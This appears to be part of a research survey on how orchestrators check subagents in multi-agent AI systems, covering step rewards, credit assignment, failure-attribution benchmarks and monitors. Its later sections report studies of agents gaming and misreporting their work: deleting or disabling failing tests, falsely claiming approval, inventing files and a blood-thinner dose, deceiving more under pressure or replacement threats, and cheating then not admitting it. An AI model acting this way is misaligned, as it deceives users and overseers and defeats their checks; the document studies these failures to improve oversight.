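An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. The researchers therefore advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. In early 2025 they thought the risks were still too small to justify using MONA on the systems of the time. Their experiments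 were small, with only two steps in each language-model task.

### Feedback on tool use

Unlike mathematical solvers, agents can often recover from a mistake, which matters for scoring. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *ToolComp* when they compared reward models on 485 tasks that require several tool calls, such as searches and calculations.

Both reward models started as Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and were trained on labels from GPT-4o. Each then chose among 30 attempts at each task by the same small model. The process reward model's choice was right 42.65% of the time and the outcome reward model's 23.89%. With a version of Llama fine-tuned on good examples, the process reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome reward model.

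That lead depended entirely on how the researchers combined the step scores into one score for the trajectory:

| Score for the whole trajectory | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of step scores | 23.06% |

Multiplying the step scores worked well for Lightman and colleagues in mathematics but did worst here. It penalises an agent for an early mistake even if the agent later corrects it. Taking the highest step score did best. That score tends to come from a late step, where success is easier to see, so the method was closer to an outcome check than its name suggests. Nath and colleagues also compared these rules on the benchmark itself, which probably makes the best one look better than it is.

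The process reward model did better when it could see what each tool returned (60.25% against 55.43%). It did worse when trained on separate scores for the agent's reasoning, choice of tool and tool input. Very detailed feedback can evidently add more noise than information. As in Lightman and colleagues' work, the reward models only selected among attempts. The researchers left it to future work to train an agent on the scores.

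### A step score from ordinary training

Labelling steps by hand is even more expensive for agents than for mathematics. Researchers often estimate a step's value by replaying the task from that point many times, but an agent can't repeatedly send the same email to see how well it works. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting step scores from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

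They compare that model with the version from before training. If training made an action more likely, it presumably helped to earn rewards. Their score, called the progress advantage, is:

*A(s, a)* = *β* × log( *π\*(a | s)* / *π₀(a | s)* )

Here *π\*(a | s)* is the trained model's probability of producing *a* in state *s*, *π₀(a | s)* is the earlier model's probability, and *β* is a constant that controls how far training could move the model from its starting point. The formula applies to each token, and the researchers combine the token scores to score a step or a trajectory.

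An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average action the agent would take in that state. Oh and colleagues proved that the formula gives exactly this advantage if the trained model is the best possible solution to its training problem. Jia and colleagues had already shown that the advantages of any agent can serve as step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Developers also use the expected future reward after each action as a step reward, but this can lead to worse behaviour because adding it up across steps counts the same future success several times.

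Oh and colleagues used their score to choose among eight attempts on four agent benchmarks. The table gives the average success rates.

| Method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the eight | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| One attempt, always using the likeliest token | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| Best trained process reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| At least one of the eight succeeded | 45.4% | 67.5% |

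The gains came mainly from online shopping and airline customer service tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks, a single attempt that always used the most likely next token scored higher than the chosen attempt for both models.

The method needs the probabilities from both versions of a model, which companies often don't release. Researchers also usually can't confirm that the trained model is close to the best solution. And the score reflects whatever training rewarded. If the trained model learned to delete failing tests because that earned rewards, it will be more likely to delete them than the earlier version, and the deletion will get a high score.

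### Dividing credit in a team

When an orchestrator uses subagents, the training program also has to divide credit among the agents. Zhang distinguishes eight units that can receive credit. The examples here come from the repair project with five subagents.

| Unit | Example |
|---|---|
| Team | The finished project passes its original tests |
| Orchestrator decision | Starting five subagents instead of two |
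| Role | How well the agents assigned to repairs do that job |
| Agent | What the invoice subagent contributed |
| Turn | One round in which that subagent reads a result and responds |
| Message | Its report that all tests pass |
| Tool call | The command that deleted the test |
| Token | One word or part of a word in that command |

The simplest method gives every agent and every step the team's score. In a run with hundreds or thousands of steps, this is a very weak signal for any one step. A single warning that a plan won't work might save the whole project, but it gets the same credit as every other contribution, and an agent that did nothing useful still shares the reward.

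Some methods estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently or been absent. C3, which Zhang describes, replaces a message with alternatives and compares the results. Another method, SHARP, estimates how much each agent adds on average to different combinations of its teammates. Both require extra computation, which grows quickly in long runs. Judging the orchestrator is harder still, because when it starts a subagent, the run doesn't show how it would have done without one.

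More detailed rewards also give agents more ways to cheat. Agents rewarded for successful tool calls may make redundant ones, and agents rewarded for messages may pad them. Among the methods Zhang reviewed, those with more detailed rewards tended to have smaller reported improvements over their own baselines. Zhang treats this only as a hypothesis, since the experiments differed too much for a direct comparison.

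Research is also uneven across the eight units. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, eight concern credit for orchestrator decisions and two concern credit for messages. None trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

### How Kimi's Agent Swarm learns to delegate

Moonshot avoided much of this problem by training only the orchestrator. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model. Their steps don't enter the training calculation, and the orchestrator treats their output as information from its environment, like a search result. Moonshot reasoned that the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which subagents worked well, so rewarding every agent for the team's result would have made training unstable.

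The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = *λ₁* × *r*(parallel) + *λ₂* × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. The second rewards it when subagents complete their assignments, because otherwise it could collect the first reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The last scores the final result of the whole task. Moonshot gradually reduced *λ₁* and *λ₂* to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counted. The extra rewards helped the orchestrator learn to delegate, but would have distorted its behaviour if they had stayed.

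Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, measured in "critical steps". For each stage, this measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start five subagents and each takes 20, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents take 101 in total. If one subagent takes 40 instead, the count rises to 41. The orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing work evenly but not from starting subagents that save no time.

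Moonshot's page for Kimi lists a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. On broad searches, the swarm scored 79.0% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison shows that an orchestrator can learn to delegate well when the final reward depends only on results. Moonshot didn't report a version that learned from judgments of each delegation, so we don't know whether that version would have done better.

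An orchestrator can also learn to run many subagents at once without using them well. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes the difference to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, for example by avoiding repetition and unnecessary waiting.

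Freezing the subagents stops them from learning bad habits from the team's reward, but the orchestrator can still learn to exploit them. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model learned to influence a frozen partner. An orchestrator trained on a flawed test of the final result could similarly learn to write assignments that lead subagents to game the test.

### From training to live supervision

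The experiments by Lightman, Nath, Oh and their colleagues all used step scores to choose among finished attempts, although researchers usually cite them in debates about training. An orchestrator could likewise give several subagents the same assignment and use step scores to pick the best trajectory. This suits tasks where each subagent can work in its own copy of a project, but not tasks with irreversible actions such as sending emails.

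Scoring steps as they happen may be less useful than scoring the finished trajectory. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the share of wrong final answers rose by one or two percentage points when a reward model chose the best option after each step instead of choosing among complete solutions. A checker that reads the whole trajectory can take into account how a doubtful step turned out.

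An orchestrator can also use scores to decide when to withhold an answer. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems where the process reward model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. An orchestrator could send such cases to a person or a stronger model. To do this, it would need a reward model whose confidence tracked correctness on the orchestrator's own tasks, which is harder to establish for open-ended work than for school mathematics.

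Training an agent with feedback on its steps doesn't remove the need to check its outcomes, or vice versa. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with rewards for each step still got 12.9% of final answers wrong. Models trained only on final answers often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, and an orchestrator that checks only answers would accept them.

MONA's rule against using results applies only to training. During a run, an orchestrator that has approved a subagent's plan can still inspect and reject the outcome. But if developers use the orchestrator's verdicts as training rewards, the next version of the subagent could learn to satisfy the orchestrator without doing the work properly.

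## Whether a checker can find the faulty step in time

Step checks prevent mistakes only if the checker recognises a bad step and acts before other work depends on it. Both are hard even when the subagent is honest. For example, the subagent repairing the invoice code might misread a tax rule and make the code charge tax before a discount instead of after it. The subagent runs no suspicious commands and hides nothing, so the checker has to notice that one ordinary-looking edit is wrong.

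### Labelling every step

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well 20 language models could do this. They took 200 tasks from four benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, GAIA, a tool-calling benchmark named BFCL, and τ²-Bench. Five models attempted each task, which produced 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Two people with training in computer science then labelled each step independently:

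- **+1:** the step is correct and moves the task forward.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

Any later step that depended on a wrong step also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake. The two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. They had seen suggested labels from three models, which might have influenced them. When a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions, their labels matched the originals 84% of the time.

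Each model then read whole trajectories and labelled every step. The second score in the table shows how often the model found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none.

| Model | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |

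The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because around 60% of the steps were correct and a judge that approved everything would score about 60%. The second column matters more to an orchestrator, which needs to intervene at the first mistake, before later steps build on it. Scores in the second column fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of trajectories, depending on the model.

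Fan and colleagues stress that models struggle to tell neutral steps from wrong ones, but the two models whose errors they break down often mistook neutral steps for correct ones. This does little harm, since an orchestrator would let the subagent continue in either case. The same models also tended to approve wrong steps, which is more serious. The difference between neutral and wrong steps matters most when an agent is stuck, because one failed attempt to open a page is neutral but several identical attempts are a mistake. A checker that sees only the latest step can't tell the two apart.

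Adding step labels did improve on judging the outcome alone. Fan and colleagues had five models choose among eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA tasks, and all five chose better when they combined their verdict on the result with their step labels. The percentages imply gains of one to eight tasks out of 53, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Unlike a checker in a live run, these judges could read how each trajectory turned out, though they were instructed to avoid hindsight. The experiment therefore measures whether models can recognise a bad step, not whether they can do so in time.

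### Finding the decisive mistake

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 runs, an algorithm had assembled a team for the task, and the team took at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One and took between 5 and 130 steps.

The judge has to name the responsible agent and the "decisive error". An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adapt, would have made the run succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, the correct answer is the earliest. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

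Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Averaged over all conditions, reading the whole log was most accurate for identifying the agent at fault, at 53.5%, and reading one step at a time was most accurate for identifying the faulty step, at 14.2%.

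Reading one step at a time comes closest to live supervision, because the judge doesn't know what happens next. Without the right answer to the task, this judge found the decisive step in 15.3% of the short runs, compared with 19.1% for random guessing. On the Magentic-One runs, it found the step in 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. It named the right agent much less often than a judge that read the whole log, and on the Magentic-One runs it used about five times as many tokens. All three methods almost never found the decisive step in the longest logs.

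Weak diagnoses of single runs can still be useful when combined. Across the Magentic-One failures, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake. A developer could use that to decide which subagent to check most closely.

### Better methods, and easier mistakes

Several systems from 2026 do much better on Who&When. EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), traces faulty information back from the failure to its source. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how agents used the information they received. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model together with the software around it.

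DUOTRACE, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), learns what steps look like in successful runs. In a failed run, it selects the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes them, along with the steps directly connected to them, to another judge. The table shows how often each method found the decisive step.

| Method | Short runs | Magentic-One runs |
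|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| CoEvo-RSI | 44.7% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| BLADE | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| DUOTRACE, with a judge called CORRECT | 58.7% | 31.0% |

DUOTRACE has the highest overall score of these systems, finding the right step in 50.0% of all the runs and the right agent in 72.3%. EMFA did better on the Magentic-One runs, but only by one run out of 58. Another method, FAMAS, found 41.4% of the decisive steps in those runs by replaying tasks and comparing the results. However, it needs the right answer, which an orchestrator usually doesn't have.

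Better methods seem to have helped more than newer models. When Su and colleagues just asked five 2026 models to find the mistake, the models found it in 3% to 12% of the Magentic-One runs and 11% to 22% of the short ones. Only one of the five beat random guessing on the short runs. The set-up also matters, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues got 38.9% on the short runs with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. None of these papers tested the strongest models of late 2026.

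Checkers often did better when they read less of a run. CORRECT found 41.9% of the decisive steps on its own and 50.0% when DUOTRACE chose what it read. BLADE looks for the points where one agent's decision relies on an earlier result. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. On three sets of runs, Guo and colleagues found that BLADE did as well as an exhaustive audit or better while checking only 13% to 23% as many of these handoffs. These results support selective checks, but both systems chose what to read after the run had finished and failed.

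Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE located 80.9% of the errors that researchers had inserted into Magentic-One runs, but only 31.0% of the errors the system made itself. Run length explains part of this gap, because BLADE located only 56.1% of planted errors in runs of more than seven steps. Even so, developers who test a checker on planted errors are likely to overrate it.

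### Failures with no decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, question how often a failure has a decisive step. They examined 596 failed runs by a small Llama model on τ-Bench's airline and retail tasks. They replayed the agent's changes to the database in each run and looked for the first change that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, had such a change. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task.

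If a subagent gives up while its goal is still within reach, an outcome check is early enough to catch the failure. The orchestrator loses some time, but it can send the subagent back to work. A step check is necessary only when an action would make the goal unreachable or cause other lasting damage.

With the same Llama model, the share of such failures was 2% on retail tasks and 36% on airline tasks. With GPT-4.1 on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, it was 87%. Because the share varies so widely, a designer would have to measure it for their own agent and task.

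Runs with no decisive step also make the benchmark scores harder to interpret. Naagarajan and Streif label these runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. On three of their datasets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. The same rule gets about 12% on the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. The 2025 judge that read one step at a time scored lower than that, while the later systems scored around 30%.

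Other failures come from how the system divides and assigns the work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes how Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. They found that poor coordination and flawed system design were as harmful as mistakes by individual models. The paper also describes a study of 10,000 trajectories in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan. If an orchestrator gives a subagent the wrong assignment, it may find nothing wrong with any of the subagent's steps.

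### Raising the alarm during a run

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can predict a run's failure from a partial record. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Runs | Best score during the run | Best score after the run |
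|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (376 coding runs) | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| τ-Bench (660 customer-service runs) | 0.645 | 0.665 |

The scores during the run are averages over records of four lengths. They are close to the scores for finished runs, which suggests that the main difficulty on τ-Bench is recognising a failure at all, rather than recognising it early. But a warning that a run will probably fail doesn't identify the step to correct. *CatchBench* also tests whether the methods can catch planted faults as they happen. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they found at most 12% of the faults. Zhao and colleagues don't treat this result as evidence, because their planted faults left marks that a trivial program could detect.

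False alarms are a particular problem when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that compares an agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) with those from successful runs. The monitor reached an AUC of 0.787 on τ-Bench. They also used another language model to judge the transcripts, and it labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating good runs from bad.

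Suppose a system makes 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. If the activation monitor is set to flag 10% of the successful runs, it raises 95 false alarms and catches about 32 of the failures, so only one alarm in four is correct. If just 10 runs fail, about one in 16 is correct. An orchestrator that stopped a subagent at every alarm would mostly interrupt successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should review first.

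### How mistakes spread through a team

The time available for a check depends on how quickly other agents use the faulty result. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked what share of the team's agents adopted it. In teams where each agent hands its work to the next, the error spread one agent at a time.

In the paper's mathematical model, an agent becomes more likely to adopt an error each time it sees the error. For example, if each exposure has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three independent exposures together have a 66% chance. Mistakes should therefore spread faster when agents read one another's messages than when they work in a chain. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, since agents are more likely to trust their own instructions than another agent's ordinary mistake.

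Subagents with separate context windows don't normally read one another's messages, so one subagent's mistake reaches the others through the orchestrator or through shared files. The orchestrator can contain mistakes that pass through it by checking each result before passing it on. But if the five subagents in the repair project share a folder, the faulty tax calculation can affect the others as soon as the subagent saves it.

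*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams whose members work independently with teams that have an orchestrator. It reports that the independent teams corrected no errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes experimental "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. It defines the factor as:

*A* = probability that the team fails / probability that a single agent fails

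The figure of 17.2 can't be an ordinary ratio of failed tasks unless single agents fail less than 5.8% of the time, because a probability can't exceed 1. Agents fail far more often than that on most benchmarks that researchers use to compare teams, which suggests that the factor measures something narrower.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also offers a simple model of what an orchestrator contributes. Suppose *n* agents each do part of a task, each independently makes an error with a small probability, and one uncaught error spoils the result. The factor is then at most *n*. If the orchestrator catches a fraction *d* of the errors, the factor falls to about *n* × (1 − *d*). Under this model, a drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would mean that the orchestrator catches about three in four errors.

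A comparison between independent and centrally coordinated teams can't establish that checking reduces errors, because an orchestrator also divides the task, writes the assignments and combines the answers, any of which could prevent errors. The coordinated teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also did much more work, with a coordination overhead of 285%. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to run the same orchestrator with and without it.

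In those experiments, teams with strong subagents and a weaker orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weaker subagents, in all three model families. On that benchmark, the subagents' ability seems to have mattered more than the orchestrator's, which suggests that checking has limits.

### Copies of one model

A checker is least useful if it makes the same mistakes as the worker. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of how copies of one model can make similar choices. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the project's history, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light,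 or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

None of these experiments included a checker, which would have a different job and see work that already exists. The agents had much the same instructions, and choosing the same name isn't an error. Anthropic expects agents to vary more when they have different backgrounds and contexts. The similar failures are the most relevant finding because they suggest that if one copy makes a mistake, others would make it too.

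A checker misses mistakes that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the subagent, just as it misses mistakes that a filter hides from it. If shared misunderstandings cause half the subagent's mistakes, the checker still catches four in five of the other half, or 40% of the total, and the success rate in the earlier 20-step example again falls from 82% to 54%. A second checker built on the same model would raise the share of mistakes caught to at most 48%, even if the two checkers were fully independent on the other mistakes.

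More capable models may not solve this problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It argues that better models write more persuasive explanations, so other agents are more likely to defer to them. The paper concerns agents that see one another's reasoning, so it also gives a reason to hide the worker's explanation from the checker.

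### A checker with different information

Two copies of a model can still reach different conclusions if they look at different evidence. In Setia and colleagues' experiment, the judge that read the trajectory and the judge that inspected the final state caught more harms together than either did alone. The experiment concerned harmful actions rather than honest reasoning errors, but it shows that a second check by the same model can help.

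However, extra information helps only if it bears on the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the right answer to the judge that read one step at a time. It then found the decisive step in 25.5% of the short runs, up from 15.3%, but its score didn't improve on the longer Magentic-One runs. A judge that knows the right answer can tell that something went wrong, but in a long run the answer may not help it much to find where.

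The other agents also have to act on what the checker knows. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that revealed the right one were each known to only one agent. An agent that had all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A checker that finds decisive evidence may therefore have little effect if its view is one vote among several. This is a reason to let a failed test block the work, as Meiklejohn's gates do, instead of leaving the agents to discuss it.

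A new tool doesn't always give a checker new information. If the checker misreads the tax rule the same way the subagent did, the faulty repair to the invoice code will pass the tests the checker writes. Old invoices that an accountant has approved would expose the mistake, because their totals don't depend on how the model reads the rule.

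## Which design catches a subagent that misreports its work

A subagent that misreads a tax rule will usually describe its faulty change accurately to the orchestrator, because it has judged the change to be correct. A subagent that misreports its work gives a false account, so the orchestrator may never see a sign that something is wrong.

Agents misreport their work in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and others disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and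 deceived someone about it.

### Four kinds of misreporting

A subagent can claim work it didn't do, invent a plausible result, or satisfy a test without doing the task. Several subagents can also cause harm together while each one's part looks innocent. The orchestrator may then misunderstand what its team is doing even if every report is true. The table shows where each kind of problem becomes visible, with examples based on the repair project.

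| Kind | Example | Report | Outcome | Trajectory | View across subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming work not done | Says it ran the tests but never did | No | Only if the work should have left something behind | Yes, the action is missing | Rarely needed |
| Inventing a result | Can't open the tax table, so makes up the rates | No | Only by comparison with a reliable source | Yes, a failed step comes before the answer | Sometimes, if another subagent looked up the same fact |
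| Satisfying the test but not the task | Deletes the failing test | No | Yes, if the check covers more than the test | Usually, if the checker understands the step | Rarely needed |
| Harm spread over several subagents | One gathers customer details, another sends a file outside the company | No | Only in the combined result, often too late | Not one at a time | Yes |

The orchestrator can't detect any of these from the report alone unless the subagent contradicts itself. Outcome checks can also miss a lie as simple as claiming to have run the tests, because running a test suite needn't change any files and the finished project may look the same either way. The orchestrator can run the tests itself to establish whether the code passes, but to find out whether the subagent told the truth, it needs the record of commands, which an ordinary program can search.

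The trajectory helps because the software, not the subagent, records the tool calls and their results. The trajectory also includes the subagent's written reasoning, which deserves less trust because it is the subagent's own account. For the same reason, an orchestrator should confirm any approval directly with the reviewing agent rather than rely on the subagent whose work needed review.

### Eleven agents with broken tools

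Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured how often agents hide a failure from the person who gave them the task. Their definition compares what the agent reports with what it did. Let *g* be the goal, *R* the final report and *τ* the trajectory. The function Φ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and upward deception occurs when:

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

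Because the function has only two values, a case meets the definition when the report shows a success and the trajectory shows a failure. The definition doesn't include intent, so an agent that fills a gap out of habit counts the same as one that sets out to mislead. Under this definition, anyone who could read the trajectory perfectly would catch every case.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Each task asked the agent to read, find or download a document and use it, but something in the environment made this impossible. The instructions never encouraged the agent to lie. A GPT-5 judge examined each final response and counted the agent as honest if it mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer really came from.

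| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tools fail | Answering as if they had worked | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answering as if it were there | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name can be read | Silently using the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
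| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting that it is missing | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In one case, an agent searched a file for the dose of a blood thinner, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". It then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. An orchestrator with the log could have noticed the mismatch immediately, while one that saw only the answer would have needed to know the right dose already.

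Some agents wrote the missing file themselves and presented it as the download. They did this in 22.3% of the tasks with no download tool and in 45.0% of those where the file didn't exist. GPT-5 often wrote such files, but it usually labelled them as synthetic, so the researchers counted it as honest. It also reported every nonexistent file, though it failed to report 72.5% of the downloads it had no tool for.

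The rates depend partly on how the tasks were written. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. Guo and colleagues tested a change to the format and three other changes on three models that had misreported especially often. The table gives the rate of unreported problems before and after each change.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
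|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Ask only for the download, with no follow-up task | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Remove hints about what the file contains | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

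A direct instruction to be honest helped most, but the agents still hid between a quarter and a half of the problems. Removing the follow-up task made them somewhat more likely to admit a failed download but didn't reduce the number of invented files.

### When the superior is an orchestrator

The superior in these experiments is a human user who sees only the final response. Most orchestrators also see only the final response by default, so they are equally exposed to misreporting. They may even invite more of it, because they often demand a fixed format so that they can combine several reports, and often put several stages of work into one assignment.

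Both habits are easy to change. The required format can include a field for anything that failed, and the orchestrator can assign the download and the analysis separately. Every assignment can also include the instruction to report problems. None of these changes requires reading the trajectory, but the experiments suggest that much misreporting would remain.

Unlike the user in these experiments, an orchestrator can usually open the subagent's files. But an invented file would pass a check that it exists, has the right name and covers the right subject. To catch the invention, the orchestrator would have to fetch the original itself or look for a successful download in the log.

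The orchestrator also passes results on to the user. If it bases its answer on an invented medical record, its own report will be honest but wrong, and the user will be a step further from the log that shows the problem. Guo and colleagues didn't study such chains or test whether agents report differently to another agent than to a person, and their models date from 2025.

An orchestrator could also resume a subagent and ask whether its report was accurate, but the answer may not help. In its tests of cybersecurity skills, AISI looked for cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and models didn't reliably admit it when asked. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

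### Reports under pressure

Guo and colleagues deliberately removed any pressure from their instructions. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested what happens when an agent has a reason to misreport. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a task have the same facts, tools and requirements, but one adds a condition of one of four types:

- **Pressure:** for example, a warning that missing a deadline may lead to the agent's replacement.
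- **Incentive:** a reward, a ranking or some other benefit.
- **Opportunity:** a gap in the checks, such as a system that trusts the agent's own statement that it has reviewed the work.
- **Conflict:** a demand that is hard to reconcile with the truth, such as keeping an earlier conclusion after new evidence contradicts it.

The agent always had the information it needed to report honestly. The table gives the average share of deceptive runs for nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

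| Type of work | Routine version | With an added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Writing code and passing tests | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long assignments in which the facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Good behaviour on routine tasks poorly predicted behaviour under pressure. On long assignments, Grok 4.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 3.1% without pressure to 99.6% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in both conditions, but its rate still rose from 1.5% to 47.8%. A developer who tests a subagent only on routine tasks could therefore badly misjudge how it behaves under pressure.

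In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. When Xu and colleagues added pressure, conflict and opportunity to tasks that already had an incentive, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%. Its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, apparently because the manipulation had become obvious. They tested only one model and one order of conditions, but the result suggests that an ordinary-looking incentive can lead to more deception than a blatant one.

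The "opportunity" condition closely resembles an orchestrator that accepts whatever its subagents report. If agents misreport more when they know nobody will look, then the choice of check affects how many false reports they make as well as how many the orchestrator finds. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rate may be lower in software work because it has tests that anyone can run. The comparison is loose, though, because the coding tasks measured whether agents gamed their tests, while the others measured whether agents made false statements.

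Some of the conditions also come close to asking for a false report. An agent told to preserve a conclusion it knows is wrong may be showing obedience more than dishonesty. An orchestrator can create the same problem through the assignments it writes. If it tells the invoice subagent to return only when every test passes, the subagent has no way to report truthfully that the repair failed.

Another language model, Claude Fable 5, labeled each run as deceptive or not. Its labels matched the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

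### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent that passes the test without completing the task may never need to lie, since it can truthfully report that the test passes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents take such shortcuts in ordinary work. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines data from Gray Swan's page with figures from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

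| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
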